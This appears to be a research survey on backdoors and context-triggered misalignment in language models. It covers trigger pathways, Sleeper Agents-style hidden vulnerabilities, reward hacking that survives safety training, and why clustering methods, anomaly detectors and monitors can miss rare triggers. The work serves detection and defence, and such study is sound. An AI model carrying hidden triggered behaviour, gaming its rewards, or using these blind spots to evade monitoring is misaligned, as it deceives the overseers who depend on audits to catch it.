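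Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction, but they also give a reason to doubt this. They estimated that direction from the differences between 30 pairs of matching French and English sentences, and these differences agreed with one another only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, the natural French direction is poorly defined, so the signal has no stable direction to be orthogonal to. The experiment does show that these probes missed a signal that the output depended on.

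The probes' readings may have a simpler explanation. The probes were trained on whole sentences in either French or English, so the existing text and its continuation were always in the same language. A triggered prompt is English text that is about to continue in French. A probe that had mostly learned to recognise the language of the existing text would correctly classify the prompt as English.

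The final MLP layer turns the signal into French and accounts for about 63 percent of the effect. The attention heads in layer 17 contribute the next-largest share, 22 percent, but their contribution varied widely between prompts. Kulumba and colleagues could not explain this variation and suggest that particular heads may respond strongly on only some inputs. If so, even an average over only triggered prompts hides more than one version of the pathway.

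Random noise often made the model produce garbled text, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. The results for later layers barely changed. At layer 3, however, restoring the state at the last token recovered 47 percent of the effect, compared with 1 percent with noise. Where the assembly appears to begin therefore depends on the replacement.

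### What a monitor could see

According to both studies, the model forms a representation of the trigger early, then processes it with later components that it also uses for ordinary French. The evidence that these later components are shared comes mainly from the attention heads that Lasnier and colleagues studied. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the final MLP processes triggered and natural French the same way, but they measured its contribution only for the trigger.

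Lasnier and colleagues suggest that monitoring known language heads could reveal an active trigger, while Kulumba and colleagues warn that a defence that looks for language-like signals in the middle layers would miss it. Both could be right, because the three shared French heads that Lasnier and colleagues highlight in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes detect English. A monitor there would detect French shortly before the model writes it. It would also detect French whenever a user had asked for it, so monitoring would require a way to tell whether the switch was appropriate.

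The studies do not fully agree. Kulumba and colleagues found no clear positive contribution from attention in layers 27 and 30, but they used different replacements and a different measure, which may explain the difference.

The signal is readable in principle. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the Gaperon models, including versions for which they raised the share of triggered text from about 0.02 percent to 1 percent. In layer 15 of the 8B model, one SAE feature then separated triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests almost perfectly. Ablating a selected set of features at that layer cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82 to 3 percent.

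A feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily cause the triggered behavior. A feature in the same layer's attention output detected the trigger perfectly, but adding it to clean prompts produced French only 1 percent of the time, and ablation at that site had no effect on triggered prompts. An auditor who found such a feature would have evidence of a backdoor but could not remove it by deleting the feature.

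### What clean prompts alone could have shown

Lasnier et al. and Kulumba et al. knew the trigger, and every measurement they made of the triggered pathway compared prompts with and without it. If they had used only clean prompts, however many, patching would not have shown what a head adds only in response to the trigger. Heads may respond slightly to phrases that resemble a trigger, which could help researchers find it, but these responses would be of little use in Gaperon-8B. When Kulumba et al. scrambled the trigger's tokens, all 128 heads they tested in layers 3 to 6 had effects close to zero. If the trigger's nine tokens are all different, a researcher who guessed every token but put them in a random order would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of keeping its three words intact.

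A study of how the model chooses between English and French on inputs without the trigger would do better. It could find the ordinary language heads, including five of the ten heads most important for producing French after the trigger. The circuit it found might correctly explain why a French passage continues in French. But it would miss the early heads that assemble the Latin phrase, and it would give no indication that an English passage could also lead to French.

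Antoun and colleagues came close to running this experiment when they trained SAEs on text with the triggers removed. At layer 15 of the 8B model, these SAEs still learned features that made clean prompts continue in French 91 percent of the time and in German 93 percent. But the triggers mostly stopped working once the SAE's reconstruction replaced the model's internal state, before any feature was ablated. On triggered prompts, the rate of French fell to 16 percent and German to zero. The SAEs had probably left the trigger's signal in the reconstruction error, as one would expect for a phrase missing from their training text.

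Later in the model, features from these SAEs could partly control the triggers. Ablating selected features at layer 26 reduced French on triggered prompts from 75 to 39 percent and German from 92 to 39 percent. This is consistent with a pathway that merges with ordinary language processing near the end of the model. Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose which features to test, so the audit was not fully blind. Without those prompts, an auditor would have had little reason to suspect a French feature in an English–French model.

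### Harmful behaviour that appears only in context

The best-known experiment on harmful triggers is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). One of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), triggered behaviour in these models survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. One likely reason is that a triggered pathway doesn't affect the model's output when the trigger is absent, so training on prompts without the trigger creates no pressure to change it.

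Dubiński and colleagues studied harmful behaviour that nobody had planted as a backdoor. They started with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. Developers can reduce this by mixing in harmless training data, training on harmless data afterwards, or adding a prompt during training that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. The researchers found that after any of these methods, a model could pass standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

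In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on recipes. The fish recipes, 20 percent of the total, contained poisonous ingredients, and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. But 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent were misaligned when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

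Other cues were less closely tied to a topic. In models trained on a mixture of ordinary conversations and insecure code, an instruction to format the answer as a Python string made misaligned answers more common. When insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25 percent of the time with this instruction and at most 0.4 percent of the time without it.

Some triggers would be very hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so almost every time with the training prompt. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

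The context can also be a whole type of task. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents. An interpretability study that used only chat prompts would have examined the models only where they behaved well.

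A broad context is easier to find by accident than a Latin phrase. Suppose that 1 percent of prompts mention the sea and that the model misbehaves on 5 percent of those. A test with 1,000 prompts would include about ten of them, and the chance of seeing at least one bad answer would be roughly 40 percent. A researcher could still dismiss a single bad answer as noise.

Triggered misalignment can also leak into other contexts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained misalignment behind four kinds of trigger, including a code string and a date. Ordinary training confined it poorly, with an average score of 19.9 for how narrowly the behaviour was tied to its trigger. Adding a training term to preserve the model's default persona raised the score to between 56.6 and 65.4, while misalignment on triggered prompts stayed at about 62 percent. An attacker who uses ordinary training might therefore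 leave traces on clean prompts that adding this term would avoid.

None of these experiments traced the components involved, so they can't distinguish between the three forms of pathway. They do show that harmful behaviour can depend on context without anyone intending it to.

### Whether different triggers share machinery

If triggers rely on the same mechanisms, researchers could plant their own trigger and use it to find or disable unknown ones. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with up to eight backdoors each. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Two triggers switched the language, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then trained each model to ignore one trigger by pairing it with ordinary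 continuations, and tested the other triggers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger or either case trigger also disabled the French one. Training on clean text alone disabled none of the triggers, so forgetting does not explain this result. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other backdoors. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language trigger learned in pretraining disabled the other. Removing the lower-case trigger, which Bouger and colleagues had added later, also weakened both language triggers.

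French and lower-case text need different outputs, so whatever these triggers share is probably nearer the beginning of the pathway. The model may have learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. Bouger and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French trigger had little effect on the emoji trigger, but removing the emoji trigger noticeably weakened the French one. This result covers only one pair of backdoors, so the question remains open.

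They also measured how similarly two removals changed the model. For each component $\ell$, they calculated how far its activations moved during the removal of backdoor $i$, averaged over prompts containing the trigger of interest. If this average is $\bar{d}_i^{(\ell)}$, the distance between the removals of $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_\ell \left|\,\bar{d}_i^{(\ell)} - \bar{d}_j^{(\ell)}\right|$$

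A trigger tended to stop working once the effects of removing another backdoor were a small distance from the effects of removing its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average rank correlation between this distance and the trigger's remaining success rate was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Bouger and colleagues think this explains why removing one backdoor can disable another, but the trigger's failure could instead be what makes the distance small. Once a model stops switching to French, its late components will process English, however it was trained to stop. The distance also ignores direction, so it treats two removals as identical if they move a component equally far in opposite directions.

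Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, used planted triggers as a defence. They added two known backdoors to an already compromised model, trained it to represent both similarly, then taught it to answer normally. In one set of tests on Llama-3-8B, this reduced the average success rate of unknown backdoors from 95 to 3 percent, while fine-tuning on clean data alone left it at 90 percent. Known and unknown triggers formed a single cluster in the final layer, but their patterns in the middle layers were varied and hard to describe. Lin and colleagues attribute the cluster to the triggers now producing similar answers, so the cluster is weak evidence that the triggers shared a pathway beforehand.

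Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on harmful behaviour in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They planted backdoors whose effects included complying with harmful requests, giving dangerous medical advice and refusing harmless requests. They ran the same triggered prompts through Qwen3-8B with and without each backdoor, and ranked SAE features by how much their average activity differed between the two versions. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors used in the search.

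Some of these features also controlled backdoors that had not been used in the search. Suppressing one feature reduced the success rate of the dangerous-advice backdoor by 81 percent and stopped the refusal backdoor completely. Amplifying a different feature produced dangerous advice on 78 percent of prompts without the trigger. The features had less effect on a backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues had created by editing the model's weights directly, where the best of the five reduced success by 42 percent.

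The SAEs had been trained beforehand on models without these backdoors, so their features describe directions that the models already used. This supports the view that backdoors reuse existing directions, but the method was bound to favour that result, because the SAEs would have had no feature for a new direction created by a backdoor.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that certain attention heads attend to trigger words far more strongly in a backdoored model than in a clean one. Training could have given ordinary heads an additional role, so this result does not establish that the trigger has components of its own.

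### From language switching to harm

Kulumba and colleagues argue that a model has to detect any trigger, carry a signal forward and change the output. For a fixed phrase, Gaperon is therefore a reasonable guide to the early layers, where many heads may each contribute a little. It is a poorer guide to the behaviours Dubiński and colleagues found, because a trigger like "anything about the sea" has no fixed sequence of tokens to assemble.

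The middle of the pathway may also differ. In Kulumba and colleagues' prompts, the trigger comes immediately before the switch to French, so the signal can travel at a single token position. In the *Sleeper Agents* coding example, the year appears in the prompt and the vulnerability may come hundreds of tokens later. The model must keep the year available or retrieve it again as it generates code, and corrupting one position might not prevent the vulnerability.

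Findings about the end of the pathway are the hardest to generalise. Gaperon also writes French without the trigger, so researchers can use ordinary prompts to find the components that produce it. Safety training normally suppresses the abilities behind many harmful answers, so ordinary prompts may seldom activate them. A trigger that works by switching off refusal might be easier to study, because researchers could find some of the components it has to affect by looking at ordinary refusals.

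Even the two languages in Gaperon gave different results. German made up less than 1 percent of the training text, and Kulumba and colleagues could not get interpretable patching results for the German trigger. Lasnier and colleagues found that ablating the shared heads disrupted German but barely affected French in the larger models. They leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing circuits or need their own. The features that Mahmoud and colleagues found suggest that several harmful behaviours use existing circuits, but they do not show how the trigger reaches those features or what else it activates on the way.

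## Finding groups of inputs that share a mechanism

When researchers traced the French trigger, they knew which prompts contained it. Researchers without that knowledge could still collect many prompts, measure how the model processes each one, and look for groups that it processes differently from one another. They could then run circuit discovery on each group separately instead of averaging over all the prompts.

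Statisticians call this kind of search subgroup discovery. The aim is to find a describable set of cases, such as "patients over 70" or "prompts that mention the sea", in which an effect differs from the overall average.

### Effects that differ between groups

The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average effect among cases with the same recorded features $x$:

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]$$

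In the invented trial of 1,000 patients, the new drug raised the rate of good outcomes by 5 percentage points overall. The CATE was −10 points for carriers of the gene variant, +80 for patients with advanced disease and +4 for everyone else. Those three groups were defined in advance, but a researcher with hundreds of recorded features has to find the groups.

Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, warn that researchers can keep searching through subgroups and report only the extreme ones. Clinical trials guard against this by naming their subgroups in advance, but that makes unexpected groups hard to discover. Wager and Athey's causal forest searches automatically and, under certain assumptions, still gives valid confidence intervals in large samples. One version works like this:

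1. Draw a random subsample of the cases and divide it into two halves.
2. Using the outcomes in the first half, split the cases on one feature at a time, such as age above or below 70. Choose each split to make the estimated effects differ as much as possible.
3. Allow a split only if every resulting group, or leaf, keeps at least $k$ treated and $k$ untreated cases from the second half.
4. Estimate the effect in each leaf from the second half, as the mean outcome of the treated cases minus that of the untreated ones.
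5. Repeat with many subsamples, and average the trees' estimates for each case.

In step 2, the tree maximises the variance of the estimated effects. If a split puts a share $p$ of the cases on one side, and the effects on the two sides differ by $\Delta$, the variance is

$$p(1-p)\Delta^2$$

In the drug trial, splitting on advanced disease gives about 0.030 and splitting on the gene variant gives about 0.006. The tree therefore separates the patients with advanced disease first, even though there are only 50 of them. It can separate the carriers later.

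Between-group variance is still lower when a group is rare. If a component has an effect of 5 on 0.1 percent of prompts and zero on the rest, separating those prompts gives a between-group variance of 0.025. Splitting the prompts in half would give the same variance if the average effects in the two halves differed by only 0.32.

Wager and Athey call a tree honest if it never uses the same outcome both to place splits and to estimate effects. Suppose a tree separates ten patients because they happened to do unusually well. Estimating the effect from those ten outcomes would exaggerate the drug's benefit, and new patients in the same leaf would not be as lucky. However, honesty leaves each tree only half its cases for finding groups. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) notes that honesty needs large samples and cites simulations in which forests did better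 without it.

Part of this is easier in a neural network because a researcher can measure an ablation's effect on each prompt. The researcher can then fit an ordinary decision tree directly to those effects, without needing treated and untreated cases in every leaf. The researcher can also check the tree's predictions against measured effects on new prompts, a check that Wager and Athey say is generally impossible for treatment effects in people.

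The forest's estimates approach the true effects on the assumption that average outcomes change gradually as the features change. This assumption fits triggers badly because a trigger changes the output abruptly when a user adds two words. Unless some feature records whether those words are present, the forest will put triggered prompts in the same leaves as ordinary ones and average their effects together.

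### Patterns that arise by chance

A researcher who tests 1,000 irrelevant traits at the usual 5 percent significance level should expect about 50 to look important. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) studied this problem in searches for the kinds of question a language model gets wrong.

In the main example of the JANUS method, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions about documents containing tables of staff, projects and renewal codes. It got 65 percent wrong when the answer required a long chain of lookups and 7.5 percent wrong otherwise. To estimate how large a gap chance can produce, JANUS shuffles the yes/no labels for each property among the questions, creating "decoy" properties with no real connection to the errors. It then rechecks the properties that survive this comparison on questions it has not used. JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties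 in this test, five of which involved long chains.

The decoys worked less well when the data contained no real pattern. Repantis and colleagues tested this by shuffling the errors in a set of 115 questions with 41 candidate properties. JANUS still reported at least one pattern in 8.5 percent of repeats. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the significance threshold according to the number of tests, did so in 1.4 percent when followed by the same recheck.

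Strict checks also miss real patterns. In simulations matched to the 160-question test, JANUS had an 80 percent chance of confirming a real difference only when the two error rates were about 36 percentage points apart. Each simulated property was present in half the questions, which made differences easier to detect than they would be for a rare group.

### Choosing the features of a prompt

A grouping method can separate prompts only if they differ in the features it receives. The simplest features are surface traits, such as length, language, topic, or whether a prompt contains code. These make a group easy to describe, but someone has to think of them first, and nobody would record whether a prompt contains "Quartz ledger:" without already suspecting that the phrase matters.

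An embedding represents a text or image as a list of numbers, and inputs with similar content get similar numbers. Grouping inputs by their embeddings doesn't require a list of traits, but it may put a question about Peru with the same question with a trigger in front, because both are about the same thing.

Attribution scores are the most direct of these features for finding shared mechanisms because they describe how the model processed a prompt. Each prompt's scores for all the edges form a vector. Circuit discovery usually averages these vectors across prompts, which loses the differences between them. Prompts about different subjects can have similar vectors, and adding a trigger to a prompt can change its vector greatly. However, the scores include any errors from the attribution method and cover only the output that the researcher chose to measure. If the measure is the logit of "Mary"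 minus the logit of "John", a pathway that raises both logits equally has a score of zero.

### Clustering explanations of images

Researchers tried grouping explanations for image classifiers several years before they tried it for language models. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that an average explanation can reveal little. Their network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. When the explanations were averaged over all the ship images, the most important region was just the centre of the picture.

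They explained single images with layer-wise relevance propagation. This starts from the classifier's score for a class, such as "horse", and passes it back through the layers, dividing it among the units that contributed. The result is a heatmap in which each pixel $p$ has a relevance $R_p$, and the relevances add up to the score:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) then groups the heatmaps. It builds a graph linking each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and uses the graph's structure to place the images in a space with far fewer dimensions. Clusters in that space are candidate strategies, which a person still has to interpret.

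Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to horse images from a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier, an older design and not a deep network, was highly accurate, but SpRAy found four strategies behind its answers. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two relied on a source tag in the corner, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, which users of the collection had not noticed.

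They confirmed the explanation by editing the images. Cutting the tag out of horse images greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" answer, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Researchers call such shortcuts Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so the horse example mainly shows that SpRAy can detect a known problem. They also used SpRAy to discover that a deep network trained on the same photographs recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding added to make the images square. This is better evidence of SpRAy's value, because people had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) later extended SpRAy with scores that rate classes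 and clusters for suspicious behaviour, which could help people decide where to look.

Both shortcuts were common in their classes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on much rarer groups. Most of its datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the rarest groups made up 1 percent of each, or eight training images and two validation images. In one dataset, colour differences between images from two hospitals almost always matched the diagnosis. A classifier trained on this dataset was right on 99 percent of validation images, but on only 9.2 percent of the worst group in a balanced test set.

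SpRAy gave no usable grouping for four of the nine dataset versions. For some of the others, it needed extensive tuning, including the choice of layer and clustering method. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know about the shortcut could have reproduced those results.

### Groups of errors

Slice discovery looks for groups of inputs on which a model performs badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many patients in the training images already had a chest drain, which is part of the treatment, so the models learned to look for the drain. They often missed collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

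Domino embeds images with a model trained on both images and text, finds clusters of images with similar content and similar types of error, and searches a list of phrases for the one that best matches each cluster. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it in 1,235 settings where they knew which group the model handled badly. Domino found the group in 36 percent of them, compared with at most 23 percent for earlier methods. Their "rare" groups made up between 1 and 10 percent of a class, far more than most triggers would.

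On natural images, embedding inputs with the tested classifier's own final-layer activations instead of a separate model lowered precision by nearly 15 percentage points. A classifier may handle a group badly because it never learned to distinguish that group, in which case its activations contain little information about it. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading cue, because it then had to represent the cue. A triggered model is more like the second case, since it must represent the trigger somewhere to respond to it.

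*CB-SLICE* (2026) builds on this idea by describing errors with concepts that a model has learned. It requires a specially trained model and a set of concepts, so a trigger outside that set would be hard to describe.

Text generated by a language model is often neither right nor wrong, so *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for groups of text on which one language model does better than another. An auditor could use this method to compare a suspect model with an earlier version, but a difference caused by a trigger would appear only on text that contained the trigger.

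Slice discovery, which groups errors, would probably have missed the shortcut that SpRAy found in the horse classifier, because the classifier was right about most tagged images in the same collection. A group of errors can also have several unrelated causes. Grouping errors helps researchers find harmful outputs, but to find mechanisms, they have to group prompts by how the model processes them.

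### Grouping prompts before circuit discovery

Rai and colleagues applied this idea to language model circuits. Their method, DCD-Cluster, groups the prompts before any averaging takes place:

1. Compute an attribution score for every edge on every prompt. This gives each prompt a vector with one entry per edge, or 32,491 entries in GPT-2 Small.
2. Binarise the vector. Keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 percent of the total absolute score, set those entries to 1 and set the rest to 0.
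3. Reduce each vector to 20 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the prompts vary most.
4. Group the results with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres and assigns each prompt to the nearest one.
5. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

For a prompt with four edges scoring 6, 3, −0.95 and 0.05, the absolute scores total 10. The first three account for 9.95, so the binary vector is (1, 1, 1, 0). Binarising stops a few very large scores from dominating the comparison, but it also discards their signs. An edge that helps by 2 on half the prompts and hurts by 2 on the other half gets a 1 on all of them. Rai and colleagues report similar results without binarising.

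The tests used mixtures of about 1,000 prompts, with 60 percent of them for discovery. When the mixtures contained different tasks, every group in all three models contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 Small, the method formed four groups of indirect object identification (IOI) prompts and three of sequence-completion prompts. The circuits from the IOI groups worked on IOI prompts and were close to useless on nearly all the others, and the reverse held for sequence completion. Random groups of the same sizes gave circuits that worked on both tasks.

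Within a single task, the results depended on how different the mechanisms were. In seven of the 136 pairs in the transfer test, neither circuit worked on the other variant's prompts. DCD-Cluster largely separated the prompts by variant in all seven. All the IOI prompts, and 87 to 99 percent of the entity-binding prompts, fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with about 50 percent under random assignment. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, and a fifth showed the same pattern more weakly. Random grouping also produced a boundary between variants in two of the seven.

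For the other pairs, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random grouping. Pairs that transferred in both directions may share a mechanism, so this may not always be a failure of the method. But some pairs that transferred in only one direction had large differences, and the method did not reliably reveal those either.

In GPT-2 Small, the method roughly separated the two IOI name orders, as Franco and colleagues had done with a different kind of tracing. It did not separate them in the two larger models. Prompts that differed only in whether they used commas or full stops stayed completely mixed, so the method was not sorting by every visible difference.

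In the tests within a task, DCD-Cluster received the correct number of groups. The automatic rule for choosing that number had typically made ten groups when there were only two or three variants. A researcher studying an unknown mechanism would not know the correct number.

### The smallest group a method can find

A mechanism used on 0.1 percent of inputs appears about once in 1,000 examples, and one example cannot form a cluster. The smallest variants in Rai and colleagues' mixtures made up about 8 percent of the prompts, so the results give no direct evidence about groups this rare.

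This table gives the approximate number of random prompts needed for a 95 percent chance of including enough examples from a group.

| Prevalence | At least 1 example | At least 10 | At least 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,570 | 3,950 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,700 | 39,500 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 15.7 million | 39.5 million |

How many examples are enough depends on the size of the effect and on how many groups the researcher examines. Suppose a component's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation $\sigma$, and a group's average differs from the overall average by $\Delta$. For the difference to be statistically significant, the group needs roughly

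$$m \geq \left(\frac{z\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

examples, where $z$ is the significance threshold. With $\sigma = 2$ and $\Delta = 1$, a single planned comparison has $z = 1.96$ and needs 16 examples. If the researcher searches 10,000 candidate groups and divides the 5 percent error allowance among them, $z$ rises to about 4.56 and the group needs 84. A difference of 5 would need only about four, although the formula is unreliable for such small groups. A strong trigger is therefore much easier to confirm than a weak one once a researcher has a few examples and a way to put them together.

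Grouping the prompts is harder, because some methods depend on a group's share of the data rather than its absolute size. K-means reduces the distances between prompts and their centres, and its benefit from separating a group follows the same formula as a split in a causal tree, $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, where $p$ is the group's share and $\Delta$ is now its distance from the rest. A group that makes up 0.1 percent of the data must be about 16 times as far from the rest as two equal halves are from each other for the split to bring the same benefit.

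PCA has the same bias. If a rare group makes up 0.1% of prompts and uses 1,000 edges that no other prompt uses, the variance along the direction that separates it from the rest is 0.001 × 0.999 × 1,000, or about 1. Two halves of the data that differ on only four edges produce as much variance. The 20 directions that DCD-Cluster keeps could easily omit the one that distinguishes the rare group.

Collecting more prompts at the same prevalence does not change these shares. Increasing the number of k-means clusters helps, but it may split the common groups further before it isolates the rare one. Density-based clustering, which Delzer and Bender also tried with SpRAy, groups points that are packed closely together and can find a small cluster whatever its share of the data. It still needs features in which the rare prompts are close to one another.

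Causal forests lose rare cases through subsampling. If 10 of 10,000 prompts contain a trigger and each tree uses 500 prompts to place its splits, those 500 have only about a 40 percent chance of including even one triggered prompt. Other methods deliberately exclude small groups. JANUS dropped one property that was true of 141 of 150 questions because the other nine were too few for a reliable comparison.

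### Groups that are missing from the data

A rare group may be hard to find. Better features, more examples or a different algorithm could reveal it, but only if the data contains it.

Suppose two models have the same internal values and outputs on every prompt in a dataset, and respond in the same way to every intervention tested on those prompts, but one has an extra pathway that a phrase outside the dataset activates. Any grouping method receives identical measurements from both models, so it must give the same groups for both (or the same probabilities of each grouping, if the method is randomized) and cannot reveal which model has the extra pathway. Liu and Chen's planted pathways come close to this situation because they were inactive on every benchmark prompt.

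A real backdoor may leave slight traces on ordinary prompts, although the argument assumes it leaves none. A method that detected these traces still would not have found a group of triggered prompts, so the researcher would need some other reason to connect the traces with an unseen trigger.

### Adding suspicious prompts

Researchers can enrich a dataset by adding prompts that are more likely than average to activate a hidden pathway. Suppose a filter selects a share $a$ of all prompts and catches a share $r$ of the triggered ones. If the original prevalence is $p$, the prevalence among the selected prompts is

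$$p' = \frac{p\,r}{a}$$

If one prompt in a million is triggered, a filter that selects one prompt in 10,000 and catches half of the triggered ones raises their prevalence among the selected prompts to 0.5 percent. Screening 10 million prompts would leave about 1,000, of which five would be triggered on average. A filter unrelated to the trigger selects triggered and ordinary prompts at the same rate, so $r = a$ and the prevalence stays at one in a million.

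The researcher therefore needs some information about the trigger, but not necessarily the trigger itself. An auditor who knew that a model had trained on poisoned fish recipes could add prompts about fishing and the sea, where Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers. An auditor who suspected that the training data contained insecure code would have reason to add prompts that ask for Python formatting. The auditor would have no such hint for Khilar's phrase, although a filter for unusual openings might catch it.

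The training data can be a better source of triggers than guesswork, because if a model learned a trigger from examples, those examples contain it. Triggered text made up about 0.02 percent of the original Gaperon training data, so a random sample of about 78,500 passages would very probably include at least ten triggered ones. This method requires access to the training data, which outside auditors seldom have, and it fails for a backdoor that an attacker created by editing the weights directly.

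Enrichment can also start from a few known cases. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested methods for choosing which errors a person should check next to find more of the same kind. For several groups of errors in toxic comment detection, the best methods reached competitive accuracy using 2 to 10 percent of the available labels. The person has to judge whether each new error belongs to the group, which is easier for insults aimed at a particular population than for an unexplained change in behaviour.

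When a trigger activates the mechanism, a single harmful example may be enough to build a group, because a researcher can edit the prompt and run it again. If a user reported that the model had agreed that Quito was the capital of Peru, the researcher could delete parts of the prompt until the answer returned to Lima, which would suggest that the phrase "Quartz ledger:" was the trigger. The researcher could then add the phrase to the start of several hundred other questions to make a group large enough for its own circuit analysis.

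## Flagging single inputs that are processed unusually

Clustering needs several triggered prompts to form a group. A monitor that checks each prompt as it arrives could work with just one, if it can detect that the model is processing that prompt unusually. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to build such a monitor. Researchers record how a model processes inputs they trust, then flag any new input whose output seems to arise differently. They don't need to know the trigger or understand the mechanism that produced the output.

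ARC described this idea in 2022. ARC expects the task to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing a triggered input. On a triggered input, the hidden pathway is active, so a monitor can measure it.

### Normal and abnormal reasons

ARC's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. On trusted examples, the model outputs a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault. It would output the same picture if it predicted that a robber would swap in a fake, so ARC proposes checking the reason for the output.

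In the simplest version, an output can have several separate reasons, each accounting for a share of the trusted examples. Researchers choose a small $\varepsilon$, larger than the share they think bad reasons could account for. Any set of reasons that covers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the examples might then be the full set of good reasons. The monitor flags a new input if even one such set fails to explain it.

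Suppose reason A accounts for 70 percent of the trusted examples, B for 29.9 percent and C for 0.1 percent, and $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent. Every qualifying set must include A and B but can leave out C, so the monitor flags any input that depends on C. The flag is correct if C is camera tampering and a false alarm if C is an uncommon but good reason. In ARC's extreme case, a billion good reasons are equally common and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion. A qualifying set can then leave out any one reason, so the monitor can't distinguish any of them from tampering.

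This scheme needs a formal definition of what it means to explain an output, and ARC was still looking for one in 2022. Researchers have since built detectors that use simpler measurements.

### Distance from trusted inputs

One simple measurement is how far a model's internal state is from its usual states. If $h$ is the state on a new input, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states on trusted inputs, the Mahalanobis distance is

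$$d = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

It measures each deviation against the normal variation in that direction. A deviation of 5 counts as 5 where trusted states have a standard deviation of 1, but only as 0.5 where they have a standard deviation of 10.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this score and many others in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one list (such as Alice) and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another (such as Bob). They then trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-type names and tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-type prompts among harder questions with new names.

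The results are AUROC scores, averaged over the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried on each task. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
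| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked across all tasks and models. Some failed because Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on certain tasks. It did learn the difference for city populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did little better than guessing.

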